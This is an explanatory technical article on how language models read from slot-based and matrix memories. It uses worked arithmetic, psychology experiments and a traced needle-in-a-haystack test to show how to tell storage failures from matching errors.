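# Tracing what a language model reads from slot-based memory, and telling matching errors from storage failures

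## How slot-based memory works and where it can fail

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned and that normally stay fixed once people start using it. The weights hold general knowledge, but not the contents of a document someone has just pasted in. If the document's first page lists the Leeds train as leaving from platform 7, and a question about the train comes fifty pages later, the model needs somewhere other than its weights to keep the platform number.

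Attention, the central mechanism of the Transformer (the standard architecture for language models), caches an entry for every past token and compares the current token with all of them. Recall is good, but memory and computation per token both grow with the length of the text. Other architectures compress all earlier text into a fixed-size state, which takes less memory and computation but loses detail. Slot-based memory is a compromise that keeps a very large bank of entries but has each token access only a few of them.

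*Sparse Delta Memory* (Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much this compromise helps. Its largest slot model has about eight billion parameters and a memory of roughly eight billion numbers. A fixed-state model that does about the same arithmetic per token has a memory of 2.2 million numbers. On RULER, a set of tests on long texts, the slot model averaged 50.3 percent, the fixed-state model 34.3 and full attention 61.3, so the slots closed somewhat more than half of the gap between the other two.

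A separate memory is also easier to inspect, because anyone with access to the model can log operations at known addresses. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, use the term "explicit memory" only for a component with its own operations for addressing, reading and updating, not for information that a model carries as a by-product of its computation.

### The basic read

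A slot is one addressable entry in slot-based memory. It usually has two vectors, or lists of numbers. The key is used to find the slot, and the value is the content the model reads from it. At the current token, the model computes a third vector, the query, and compares it with the keys. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) compares this arrangement to a book with an index, where the index helps a reader find the page but contains none of the text. Because keys and values are separate, training can shape the keys to distinguish entries and the values to store content faithfully.

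Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, write the standard read in four steps, for a query q and slots with keys K_i and values V_i:

1. Score every slot: s_i = q · K_i, the sum of the products of matching coordinates.
2. Keep only the k slots with the highest scores.
3. Turn those k scores into weights that add up to 1, with the softmax function: w_i = exp(s_i) / (sum of exp(s_j) over the k slots).
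4. Return the weighted sum of the values, w_i V_i added up over the k slots.

This invented example has four slots and k = 2. The first coordinate of a key stands for "about a train", and the second is positive for Leeds and negative for York. The first coordinate of a value pushes the model's output towards "7", and the second pushes it towards "3". Real vectors have many more coordinates, and nobody can label them so neatly. When asked which platform the Leeds train leaves from, the model computes the query (3, 1).

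| Slot | Content | Key | Value | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leeds train, platform 7 | (1, 1) | (10, 0) | 4 | 0.88 |
| 2 | York train, platform 3 | (1, −1) | (0, 10) | 2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | Leeds weather | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | none |
| 4 | York hotel | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | −1 | none |

The score of slot 1 is 3×1 + 1×1 = 4. The cut-off keeps slots 1 and 2, and softmax gives slot 1 a weight of exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(2)), or 0.88. The read returns 0.88 × (10, 0) + 0.12 × (0, 10) = (8.8, 1.2), which leans strongly towards "7". Without the cut-off, slots 3 and 4 would have shared a little under 5 percent of the weight. With it, they contribute nothing, so two addresses and two weights fully explain where this output came from. A real model performs many such reads for each token, in several layers, so a full explanation requires many more addresses and weights.

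### What an entry holds

How far an address leads back to the input depends on what the memory keeps at that address.

A cache keeps one entry per past token. Ordinary attention reads it with the steps above, except for the cut-off, which some recent large models have restored to save computation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small scoring module, the lightning indexer, that rates every earlier token against the current one and passes only the highest-scoring tokens to the main attention. It passes on 2,048 tokens, according to *IndexCache* (2026), and *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) lists GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 as models that use the same mechanism. A cache is the easy case for tracing because entry number 500 comes from token number 500 and no later token overwrites it. In the upper layers, however, a token's vector has already absorbed information from the tokens before it, so the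 address identifies the entry's token but not the source of everything in the entry.

The number of rewritable slots is fixed and many tokens share each one, so a slot's address alone isn't enough to tell which words filled it. In the memory of Cabannes and colleagues, each layer has several parallel units (heads), and in each head every token picks 64 slots to write to and, independently, 64 to read from. A write first shrinks the contents of the chosen slots. It then reads what the memory returns for the new key and adds only the difference between that and the new value. All other slots stay the same. To find 64 slots among 57,600 without scoring each one, the model computes two lists of 240 scores, and every slot's score is the sum of one number from each list. This method, called product keys, dates back to *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019). The fast-weight product key memory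 of Zhao and Jones, which rewrites its slots as it processes a text, also uses it.

In the 2019 design, only training fills the slots. The same is true of Engram, a lookup module that *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) adds to a model for fixed knowledge. One can list the slots that the model used from such a memory, but cannot trace them to a passage in the input, because their contents did not come from the input.

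A single-matrix memory has no separate entries. For each item, the model multiplies every coordinate of the key with every coordinate of the value and adds the resulting grid to a running total, M. To read, it multiplies the query by M. For the four slots above, M has the rows (10, 10) and (10, −10), and the query (3, 1) returns (40, 20). This still favours "7", but by two to one, compared with about seven to one for the slot read. There is no cut-off to exclude York. As *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) points out, the plain version adds every association to the matrix and removes none. Nothing in M's four numbers marks which part belongs to Leeds. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, use this point to distinguish the families, noting that a state of this kind may cover the entire text but leaves no single past token available for selection.

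Many systems also keep a memory outside the model, as text. A program condenses conversations into notes or facts and stores them in a database. When a new question arrives, the program finds the closest matches and adds them to the model's prompt. A note serves roughly as the value, a numerical summary of its meaning often serves as the key, and the search usually returns the top k matches. This memory is very convenient to inspect because a person can open the database and read it.

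### One fact, five stages

For the model to answer "7", the Leeds sentence has to get through five stages.

The first step in slot-based memory is to choose whether to write a token and to which slot. *Raven* (2026) treats the choice of which slots to write and which to preserve as the central problem for any memory of limited size. In *Write What Matters*, Chen and Cheng (2026) separated the decision to write from the choice of how many slots to use, and found that the best policy depends on the text. When three quarters of the tokens were filler, a learned gate that could skip tokens reached an accuracy of 0.222 on long inputs, against 0.048 for writing everything. When every token was a fact that a question might ask for, skipping lowered accuracy from 0.472 to 0.337. A gate that used the correct labels to write only the facts reached 0.372 on the text with filler. Most answers were therefore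 wrong even with perfect decisions about what to store, so those errors must come from a later step.

After an item is written, the memory has to retain it while the model reads the text between the first page and the question. During that time, gates shrink old contents, later tokens write into the same slots, and items with similar keys interfere with each other. Some of this is desirable. When Cabannes and colleagues changed an item's value several times within a text, the new writes went largely to the same slots as the old ones, and the model returned the latest value in 47 of 48 trials.

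Matching begins when the question arrives and the model computes a query. It can fail even when the memory has lost nothing. *State Space Attention* (2026) reports testing 24 training recipes on small Transformers, which keep the full context. The best shared recipe solved six of twelve cases. The models failed the other six because they had not learned to select by the query, not because content had been lost.

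Aggregation mixes the selected values into one vector. The right slot may be among the k and still carry too little weight to matter.

Finally, the rest of the network has to turn the returned vector into the right token, in competition with everything else that feeds into the output. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) suggests that much can go wrong at this step. Across five models, performance on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by 13.9 to 85 percent as inputs grew longer, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information.

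### Three failures, one wrong answer

A storage failure occurs when the needed content was never written to memory, was written too weakly, or was not retained until the question. A matching error occurs when the memory holds the content but the query matches other entries instead. A use failure occurs when the read returns the right content but the rest of the model does not turn it into the right answer.

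Suppose the model says that the Leeds train leaves from platform 3. Each of the three could be behind it.

- **Matching error.** All four slots are intact, but the query comes out as (1, −2), tilted towards York. The York train now scores 3 and the York hotel 2, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The read returns (0, 7.3).
- **Storage failure.** The query is the correct (3, 1), but the model never wrote the Leeds train down. The best remaining slots are the York train, with a score of 2, and the Leeds weather, with 1. The weights are again 0.73 and 0.27, and the read returns (0, 7.3).
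- **Use failure.** The read returns (8.8, 1.2), as it should. A more recent sentence about platform 3 reaches the output by way of ordinary attention and has the stronger effect.

The matching error and the storage failure send the same vector to the rest of the network, so studying the later layers could not separate them. Their remedies have little in common, though. Rewording the question might produce a better query and fix the matching error, but it will not recover a sentence that is not in memory.

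Aggregation creates a borderline case. With the query (3, −1), the read selects the Leeds train and the York train but reverses their weights, returning (1.2, 8.8). The answer is still "3", even though the right slot appears in the list. It makes sense to count this as a matching error because the same scores determine both the selection and the weights. Finding the right slot in a trace therefore does not prove that the read worked correctly.

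Real models show something close to this split. In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) took pairs of prompts with different correct answers and replaced the attention keys or values of one prompt with those of the other. When only the keys were replaced, the models gave the right answer only about 30 to 40 percent of the time. When the values were replaced, the models tended to answer as if they had received the other prompt, in at least 50 percent of cases for OLMo 2 and up to 90 percent for Qwen2.5. Replacing the values resembles overwriting a slot more than emptying it, so it covers only part of what storage failure means here.

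The most common kind of failure has differed between the systems studied so far, so one can't assume a particular kind. *Self-Keyed In-Parameter Memorization for External Memory-Free Dialogue Recall in Frozen Language Models* (2026) classifies 59 failures of a method that stores facts from conversations in a model's parameters: 44 arose during storage, 15 while the model was generating the answer, and none in finding the stored fact. In *Memory in the Loop* (2026), by contrast, an AI agent's store never lost a fact, and all the misses came from how the agent consulted it. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) reports both patterns. For memories kept as written notes, about 80 percent of the loss in accuracy arose at the writing stage, while for original passages that a search engine looks up, 81 percent arose in the search.

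### What a diagnosis needs

A diagnosis therefore has to establish what the model read, what it had written, and whether the needed content was in memory when the question came. An access trace lists the slots the model read at each generation step and their weights. In the example, the York train has the highest weight in both the matching error and the storage failure, so the trace alone cannot distinguish them. A record of writes shows which input token went to which slot. It would show that the model wrote the Leeds sentence to memory, but not that the sentence was still there fifty pages later. Establishing that requires a direct test of the memory's contents.

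Text-based stores make the test simple. In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) give a judging model the full store and the search results. The model checks, in order, whether any trace of the fact is in the store, whether the critical details survived, whether the search found it, and whether the model being tested then used it. Each check applies only if the previous one passed. Without a record of the write, they cannot distinguish a system that garbled a fact before discarding it from one that never tried to save it, even though they can see the whole store.

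Researchers cannot read the entries in a neural memory directly, so they usually train a probe, a simple model that predicts the missing fact from the memory's numbers. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) tested Mamba, a family of fixed-state models, by giving it a phonebook and asking for one person's number. Putting a marker word in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phonebooks. In a variant with professions instead of numbers, probes recovered the target from the state more reliably with the marker, which suggests that storage was weak without it. The researchers then copied the gate values for about ten tokens from the run with the marker into the run without it, and accuracy rose nearly to the level of the marked run.

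That last step is an intervention, a deliberate change made to see whether the output changes too. Logs of addresses, weights and gates record the reads and writes. Probes test whether information is present in a slot, and entries stored as text can be read directly. None of these methods shows whether a slot in the trace affected the answer, which can only be tested by altering or removing the slot and running the model again.

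## What theory predicts about lost and unreachable memories

Psychologists had to tell lost memories from unreachable ones long before anyone could log a memory access. They could not inspect a person's memory directly, so they changed the conditions of recall and measured how much people remembered.

### Available and accessible memories

A memory is available if the person still holds it, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the present conditions. *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) tested this distinction on 929 high-school students. The students heard lists of 12, 24 or 48 words, with a category name before each word or group of words, such as "weapons" before "bomb, cannon". Half then wrote down the words they remembered on a blank form, and the other half used a form that listed the category names. On a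 list of 48 words from 48 categories, the names raised average recall by 126 percent, from about 16 words to about 35.

Both groups of students had heard the same recording without knowing how they would be tested, so their memories should have held the same material when the test began. The difference had to come from retrieval or guessing. Tulving and Pearlstone checked for guessing on a 24-word list where the cues had helped little. Lucky guesses would have added about 0.16 correct words per student, but the actual gain was more than ten times as large. Students who remembered any word from a category also remembered about as many of its words without the cue as with it, 2.32 on average, so the cues helped by giving them access to whole categories they had missed.

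This proves only that the words students recalled were available. Even with the cues, students missed about a quarter of the 48 words, and Tulving and Pearlstone did not rule out that some of those had decayed or been erased. A single miss doesn't prove that a word was lost, either. In an experiment described by Koriat (2000), people studied one list and took three recall tests in a row, and only about half of the words came back on all three tests.

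This kind of inference requires everything before the test to stay the same. Yarden and colleagues put a marker word in front of a phonebook entry, where it could change what the model stored when it read the entry. A hint in the question comes after the model has read everything, so it can only affect what happens from then on.

### Cues have to fit what was stored

Some cues fail even though they are closely related to the answer. In Thomson and Tulving (1970), *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, people studied words next to weakly related cues, such as BLACK with "train". When they got the same weak cues at the test, they recalled 18.3 of 24 words on average. When they unexpectedly got strong associates such as "white" instead, they recalled about 5.5, no better than people who got no cues. Yet the strong cues helped people who had studied the words alone. In an earlier experiment in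 the same series, however, strong cues gave some help even after study with weak ones.

Tulving and Thomson generalised this in their 1973 encoding specificity principle, which holds that what a person encodes about an item determines which cues can retrieve it later. *Encoding specificity revisited* (2012) recounts their best-known experiment. People studied pairs such as whisky–WATER. Later they wrote down words that "lake" brought to mind, often including "water", and circled any they recognised from the study list. They recognised only 24 percent of the studied words they had written, but recalled 63 percent when given "whisky" and the other original cues, so the original cues worked better than the studied words themselves.

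Dinh and colleagues apply the principle to attention and distinguish three cases. If the match works and the content is there, retrieval succeeds. If the match fails but the content is there, the model is like a person with a word on the tip of the tongue. They conjecture that a match without the right content produces a hallucination. This is plausible for a softmax read, which always returns something because its weights add up to 1 even when no entry fits the query.

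The main objection to encoding specificity is that a good match between cue and memory isn't enough for retrieval. Badham, Poirier and colleagues (2016), in *Aging and Memory as Discrimination*, trained younger and older adults on sets of three pictures (two cues and a target). Some cues belonged to one target and others to two. A second cue helped only if it also set the target apart from its competitors. In an earlier experiment they describe, adding a shared cue to a unique one made retrieval worse, although it restored more of the original scene. *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall* reviews the same objection and notes that even an identical cue guarantees only a nominal match with the memory, which may not be functional.

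A slot read has the same property, since adding the same amount to every score changes neither the top k nor the softmax weights. If every entry is about a train, the word "train" in the question doesn't help find the right one.

### The case that retrieval is the bottleneck

Gershman and colleagues build a general theory on such findings. In their view, retrieval limits human memory more than storage capacity does, and most forgetting comes from interference between memories that are still stored.

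They argue that, with enough compression, capacity may not be the tightest limit on memory. Estimates of how much the brain can store range from 10^7 to 10^15 bits, and estimates of what the senses deliver over a lifetime range from 10^13 to 10^17 bits. The argument is rough because these ranges are too wide to settle much.

The behavioural evidence is better. People recall a smaller share of a list as it grows from 5 to 20 words, but they keep some memories for decades with little rehearsal. If new items pushed out old ones at the rate that short lists suggest, little should survive that long. In a 1970 experiment by Shiffrin, people had to recall the list before the most recent one. Their success depended on the length of the list they were recalling, not the length of the newer one. Berens and colleagues asked people to remember where words had appeared. Over time people retrieved fewer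 locations, but they retrieved those just as precisely as before. Many animals and people have also recovered from amnesia, sometimes after a single reminder.

Gershman and colleagues add two simulations. In one, training a small memory did push its keys apart and move its values to the content it had to return. In the other, on forgetting, a network learned to tell the handwritten digits 0 and 1 apart with about 99 percent accuracy, then learned to distinguish T-shirts from trousers. Its accuracy on the digits then fell to about 9 percent. Each layer's final weights equal its initial weights plus a contribution from every training step, and each contribution is a key multiplied by a value. When Gershman and colleagues multiplied the contributions from the digit training by a number greater than 1, the network could classify the digits again without retraining.

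This shows that the digit training was still part of the sum. But to amplify it, the experimenters had to know which part of the sum came from the digits, and that part cannot be identified from the final weights alone. The network had no way to amplify it by itself.

The theory is also hard to refute in people, because any memory that stays missing might come back with a better cue that nobody has tried. Gershman and colleagues call the links they draw between brains and machines speculative. In language models, some losses are certain. Later writes to a rewritable slot can destroy its contents, and no cue will bring them back, so this kind of memory doesn't fit the theory. A cache that keeps every token fits it well, since any error must occur after storage.

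### Interference in a matrix memory

In a single-matrix memory, the interference between items grows with their number. Let C be the matrix and M the number of stored pairs, each with a key k_u and a value v_u:

C = sum over u of k_u v_uᵀ

The superscript T turns the value into a row. Reading with a query q gives

qᵀC = sum over u of (q · k_u) v_uᵀ

Every stored value comes back, weighted by how well its key fits the query. If the query is exactly the key of item j, and all keys have length 1, the result is

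v_j + sum over all u other than j of (k_j · k_u) v_u

The second term is crosstalk. It vanishes if all keys are orthogonal (at right angles to each other), and it stays small if they are nearly so, as *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) notes. But a space with d dimensions has room for only d orthogonal keys. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) uses this limit to explain why models with a fixed-size state have trouble with long texts. Once there are more than d associations, some reads must return a mixture. *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016) reaches a similar limit by counting weights. A memory with N² weights can't be expected to hold more than N vectors of N numbers each.

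Random keys are not exactly orthogonal, so crosstalk starts well before that limit. Its size follows in three steps:

1. The squared coordinates of a key of length 1 add up to 1. In a random direction, each of the d squared coordinates therefore averages 1/d. The product k_j · k_u is the coordinate of k_u along k_j, so it has mean 0 and variance 1/d.
2. If all values have length 1, each of the other M − 1 items adds an average of 1/d to the squared length of the crosstalk. Products of different items with k_j are uncorrelated, so the cross terms average out to zero.
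3. The target has squared length 1, so the variance of the crosstalk relative to the signal is (M − 1)/d.

With d = 64 and M = 16, this ratio is 15/64, or 0.23, so the crosstalk is typically about half as long as the target value (the square root of 0.23 is 0.48). With M = 257, the ratio is 256/64 = 4, so the crosstalk is twice as long as the target. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) arrives at nearly the same ratio, N/d for N pairs, and concludes that reliable recall needs at least about as many dimensions as pairs.

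Many current models write to the matrix with the delta rule, the same read-then-correct update that Cabannes and colleagues use for slots. According to *Direct access attention* (2026), this removes interference but adds no storage capacity, because every write still goes into the same matrix.

### Displacement in a slot memory

Gershman and colleagues write the matrix read and the softmax read as the same formula, in which the model scores the keys and adds up the values, except that softmax first exaggerates the differences between the scores. The cut-off in a top-k read removes most crosstalk, but it also lets a small error in the query change which entries the model reads. Gershman and colleagues make this point about the extreme case of reading only the best match, which is ideal when there is no noise but fragile otherwise.

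A matching error occurs when distractors with keys closer to the query push the target out of the top k. The risk grows with the number of entries. Suppose the query and all keys are vectors of length 1 in 64 dimensions, and the target scores only 0.4 because the question is worded differently from the stored sentence. A random distractor has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of scoring higher. The chance that at least one distractor outranks the target is about 5 percent with 100 distractors, 38 percent with 1,000, and 99 percent with 10,000. Reading more slots makes the target less likely to be missed. With 10,000 distractors, it is among the top eight about 89 percent of the time, although it then shares the weight with entries that score higher.

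Real distractors are rarely random. In a timetable, every line mentions trains, times and platforms, so the keys are probably similar. If these similar entries score 0.3 on average, with the same spread as before, about one in five scores higher than the target. A handful of them can then interfere with retrieval as much as a thousand unrelated entries.

*A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) divides the retrieval error of one type of matrix memory into two parts. A larger memory reduces one part but not the other, which depends on how similar the stored items' representations are. Slot memories have a different design but the same problem with similar keys, since adding slots doesn't move the existing keys apart.

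### When the content is there but the model can't get it out

In a slot memory, it is usually clear in principle whether the target's value is intact. Crosstalk makes this much less clear.

The 16 random keys in 64 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, which means that no key is a linear combination of the others. Some query therefore has a dot product of 1 with the target's key and 0 with each of the other 15, and it returns the target value exactly. The matrix has lost nothing, but a model that queries with the key itself gets the value plus crosstalk about half as long.

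The Leeds and York entries show a simpler version. Querying their matrix with (3, 1) returned (40, 20), a mixture of platforms 7 and 3. Querying it with (1, 1) would have returned (20, 0), which is platform 7 alone.

With 257 pairs, exact recovery is no longer possible in general. If the values also have 64 coordinates, the matrix has only 4,096 numbers, while the values together have 16,448. Some information still remains. If the values are random too, and a reader picks from a list of all 257 values the one closest to what the matrix returns, a rough calculation suggests the reader would be right about 70 percent of the time, even though the crosstalk is twice as long as the signal.

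Whether an item counts as lost therefore depends on how it is read and what counts as success. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) studies this for the best possible matrix, rather than the simple sum above. When the number of associations grows in proportion to d², no matrix can rank the correct answer first for every item, but it may still be possible to keep the correct answers near the top.

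The definitions of matching error and storage failure don't cover this case well. A reader that knows the other keys or the possible values can recover the content, but the model's own read can't. This was true of the digits in the simulation by Gershman and colleagues. It may also be true of facts that a probe decodes from a recurrent model that gave the wrong answer, because a trained probe can recover more than the model's own read does.

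Testing the model's own read is therefore also useful. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* mentions LoLA, a method that does something similar while the model runs. LoLA measures how badly the state recalls its own key-value pairs and keeps the pairs it recalls worst in a separate cache.

### Changing the cue, the load or the stored item

The accounts make different predictions for three changes that an experimenter can make without opening the memory.

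| Cause of the error | Better cue | More entries | Writing the item again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching error in a slot memory | Restores the answer if it separates the target from its rivals | More rivals outrank the target, whose value stays the same | Helps if the new copy's key is closer to the query |
| Storage failure | No effect, apart from better guesses | More overwriting if the number of slots is fixed | Restores the answer |
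| Crosstalk in a matrix memory | Helps if the new query overlaps less with other keys | Errors increase gradually | Strengthens the item and adds noise to others |

A better cue is probably the most useful of the three, but it can show only that content was stored, not that it was lost. If rewording the question brings the answer back, the memory held the content, provided the new wording did not give the answer away. If the answer doesn't come back, the content may be gone, or the new wording may be another poor cue, like "white" in place of "train".

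The effect of load depends on what the extra text does. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) trained very small models with a state of 1,024 numbers to recall key-value pairs. The recall accuracy of Gated DeltaNet, a matrix memory that uses the delta rule, was 1.00 with 8 pairs, 0.97 with 16 and 0.52 with 32, the gradual decline one would expect from limited capacity. With a small filter that mixes neighbouring tokens, its accuracy on 32 pairs was 0.98.

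Boesch and Wee then gave the models only 4 pairs, followed by distractors. All the fixed-state models, including the one with the filter, scored no better than chance, even on sequences of just 64 tokens. Attention scored 1.00. Limited capacity can't explain this with so few pairs, and slow decay can't either, because accuracy was no worse on longer sequences. Boesch and Wee infer that the distractors overwrote the pairs because the models had never learned what to ignore. When they varied the distance between pairs and question during training, the same architecture solved the task in 7 of 10 runs. When they kept the distance fixed but gave more feedback per text, it solved the task in 1 of 10. If they are right, this was a storage failure in a memory with plenty of room, but they inferred the overwriting from scores and did not observe it in the state.

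Writing the item again is the least useful way to tell the accounts apart, because it can help in all three cases. In the additive matrix, a second copy doubles the target's contribution and leaves its crosstalk unchanged, so the relative variance falls to a quarter. With 257 pairs in 64 dimensions, it drops from 4 to 1 for the target and rises from 4 to about 4.05 for every other item. Under the delta rule, a full-strength second write makes the matrix return exactly the right value for that key, until later writes disturb it. In a cache, the repeated sentence gets new entries whose keys reflect a different context and may match the question better. Repetition can be more informative when the answer stays wrong, because the fault then probably lies in the query or in what the model does with the result, unless the model also failed to store the second copy, which a write record can help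 to check.

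## A worked case: tracing a retrieved number back to the text

Zhao and Jones of Sakana AI published their fast-weight product key memory in January 2026 and revised the paper in February. The memory fills its slots from the text the model is reading, so a researcher with a record of the writes can trace a number in the model's answer back to the sentence it came from. In the January version, Zhao and Jones attributed reading errors to matching rather than storage, which makes the paper a good case for seeing how far a trace can support such a claim.

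The traced model is small, with 12 layers. Most layers use Gated DeltaNet, a matrix memory, and one in four uses attention that reaches back only 512 tokens. Layers 2 and 10 each also have a product key memory with rewritable slots. Layer 6 has a third product key memory, whose slots are filled only during training.

### How a query finds eight slots

Each rewritable memory has 262,144 slots, and each slot has a value of 512 numbers but no key of its own. The keys come from two lists, called codebooks, with 512 sub-keys in each. Every slot belongs to one pair of sub-keys, one from each codebook, and 512 × 512 makes 262,144. A read works like this:

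1. Split the query into two halves.
2. Score the first half against the first codebook and the second half against the second.
3. Keep the eight best sub-keys from each codebook.
4. Add the two scores for each of the 64 possible pairs, and keep the eight best pairs.
5. Average the eight values with softmax weights, as in any top-k read.

This takes 1,024 comparisons and 64 additions, and it finds the same eight slots as a search through all 262,144. If a slot's first sub-key is not among the best eight in its codebook, then eight other sub-keys score higher. Pairing each of them with the slot's second sub-key gives eight slots with higher totals, so the original slot can't be in the top eight.

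The scores depend on distance and are not dot products. If d is the distance between half of the query and a sub-key, the score is −log(ε + d²), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero later. Softmax takes the exponential and so cancels the logarithm. A slot's weight ends up proportional to

1 / ((ε + d₁²)(ε + d₂²))

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances in the two codebooks. Zhao and Jones report that training with dot products often diverged or left the model using only a few slots.

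As a small example, take only the two nearest sub-keys in each codebook and ignore ε. The squared distances are 1 and 4 in the first codebook, and 1 and 2 in the second. The four slots get these weights:

| | Second codebook: 1 | Second codebook: 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First codebook: 1** | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| **First codebook: 4** | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Because 512 slots share each sub-key, a slot can be close to a query even if no token has ever written to it. Other tokens may have used each of its two sub-keys in other pairs. Whenever a sub-key moves, the addresses of all 512 slots that share it also move.

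### How the memory writes

The memory learns to predict what comes next by pairing each token's query with the value of the following token, which Zhao and Jones call a lookahead target. When the model reads 964876, the query at the 9 is paired with the value for the 6. Later, when the model has just produced a 9 in a similar context, a similar query should retrieve the 6. When Zhao and Jones removed design choices one at a time, removing the lookahead target hurt performance most.

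A gate, g, controls how much the memory contributes to the layer's output at each token. The model computes g, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token's internal state. If v̂ is the vector that the memory returns, the layer outputs g times v̂ plus (1 − g) times the current token's own value.

The gate also scales the write. For each token, the memory compares v̂ with the target value v and measures the error as

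½ g ‖v − v̂‖²

It then takes one step of gradient descent, which changes each number in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Since v̂ is the sum of s_i V_i over the eight slots, with s_i for the weights and V_i for the values, the step comes to

V_i ← V_i + g s_i (v − v̂) / N_i

N_i is the number of tokens in the current stretch of text that used slot i. Dividing by it averages the changes when several tokens write to the same slot. Slots with larger weights change more, and each token changes only the eight slots it read. Unlike the memory of Cabannes and colleagues, this one writes to the slots it has just read.

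A separate update moves the sub-keys and rewards the model for spreading its reads over many of them. Without this update, the model retrieved hidden numbers less accurately.

The model normally reads 512 tokens and then writes all their changes to memory at once, so a token can't retrieve anything from its own stretch of text. In the test used for this trace, the stretch is the entire text, so the model writes once after reading everything and doesn't write again while it answers.

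### Making the trace

While the model writes to memory, the log records three things about each slot's latest update: the token that supplied the query, the token that supplied the target value, and the words around them. While the model answers, the log lists the eight slots the model reads in each of the two layers, or 16 for every token produced. A slot is a hit if its recorded target is the token the model should produce next.

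The labels "query token" and "target token" are shorthand, because the memory stores vectors, which by layer 10 also reflect earlier tokens. A record such as "9, then 6" shows where the vectors came from but doesn't decode them.

A slot also counts as a hit whenever its target token is correct, even if that token came from a different number. If the next digit should be 6, a slot filled by a 6 from another number counts. Among random digits this would happen about one time in ten, so chance can explain a few hits but not a majority.

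### The six digits of 964876

The test has five facts, or needles, hidden at random positions in about 4,000 tokens of text from LAMBADA, a language-modelling dataset. Each needle pairs a four-character ID with a six-digit number, and the model is asked for one of the numbers. In the example Zhao and Jones print, the ID is 8320 and the number is 964876. The model read the text four times and then answered correctly.

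| Digit to produce | Digit just before it | Hits out of 16 | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | none | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 9 | 13 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | 10 | 6 |

Over the whole answer, 64 of the 96 slots were hits. Zhao and Jones write that most of the retrieved slots hold the right tokens, which is true overall but not for the first digit. That digit is probably the hardest. Every needle has the same format, so the token just before the number is presumably the same in all five, and only the ID further back distinguishes them. Once the model has produced the 9, that digit also helps narrow down which needle is the right one.

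The count gives all 16 slots equal weight, but the model does not. Each layer averages its own eight slots with unequal weights and scales the result by its own gate. Layer 10 also forms its query only after layer 2 has returned its result. The seven hits at the first digit could carry most of the weight there, and the thirteen at the second could in principle carry less than half.

The model may also have answered without needing the memory. The needle is 89.66 percent of the way through the text. If that percentage is measured in tokens, the needle is about 420 tokens before the end, and the model's attention layers reach back 512. With a short question right after the text, those layers could have read 964876 directly. A needle from the first half of the text would have been a better choice, because attention could not have reached it in one step.

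### What the 32 misses contained

The missed slots fall into four groups, and the record alone doesn't fully explain any of them.

| Last record in the slot | Most direct explanation | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| The same query token, but different text before it | The query followed the last token more than the ID | The needle wrote here too, and another token's record replaced its own |
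| An unrelated token | The query landed near slots the needle never used | The same replacement |
| Nothing | The query landed where no logged token had written | The sub-keys moved after the needle was written |
| A needle that isn't in the current text | Stale content from an earlier text | Several texts shared one memory during the test |

About 6 of the 32 misses had the same query token as the current step. The other 26 or so were unrelated tokens, empty slots and needles from elsewhere.

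The needles from elsewhere could be left over from earlier texts. Reading a text of 4,096 tokens takes 32,768 slot accesses in each layer (eight per token), which touch at most an eighth of the 262,144 slots. The rest keep whatever was there before. An old needle also has the same format as the one in question, so its address is likely to be close to the query. Zhao and Jones mention that all the texts in a batch share one set of fast weights, so if the test ran several texts at once, these needles could also have come from a text that the model was reading at the same time.

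The ambiguity in the first two rows of the table matters more, because it makes a matching error look the same as a partial loss. Suppose the needle, the token that carries the needed digit, wrote to slots A to H in one layer, and the model later reads A to E, X, Y and Z when it answers. The log labels A to D as hits and counts E, X, Y and Z as the same kind of miss, because all four now hold other tokens' records. But the needle did write to E before another token overwrote it, while X, Y and Z never held the needle. F, G and H may still hold the digit, but the trace omits them because the model didn't read them.

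With a record of every write, one could compare the slots that the needle's token wrote to with the slots read, and classify each miss as a matching error or a storage failure. A record of only the latest write to each slot isn't enough, particularly since tokens often share slots. On LAMBADA text, 83 percent of accesses in stretches of 32,000 tokens went to slots that more than one token used.

An empty slot is a little more informative. If no logged token has written to it, nothing from the current text can have overwritten the needle there, so the remaining explanation is that the model wrote to one address and read from another. The query isn't necessarily at fault, because every update, including the one that writes the needle, also moves sub-keys.

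### The prefix-matching claim

The January version of the paper attributed retrieval errors to imperfect matching of prefixes (the text leading up to the current token) "rather than storage failure". The digits 6 and 8 in this needle show how such an error could arise. In 964876, a 4 follows the first 6, while the last 6 ends the number. If the model also splits the ID into single digits, a 3 follows the 8 in 8320 and a 7 follows the 8 in 964876. A query that reflected only the last token could not distinguish between the two 6s or between the two 8s.

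The storage part of the claim holds for this example, at least in a weak form. Every step had at least seven hits, so the memory held the needed digit each time, though individual slots may have lost their copies of it.

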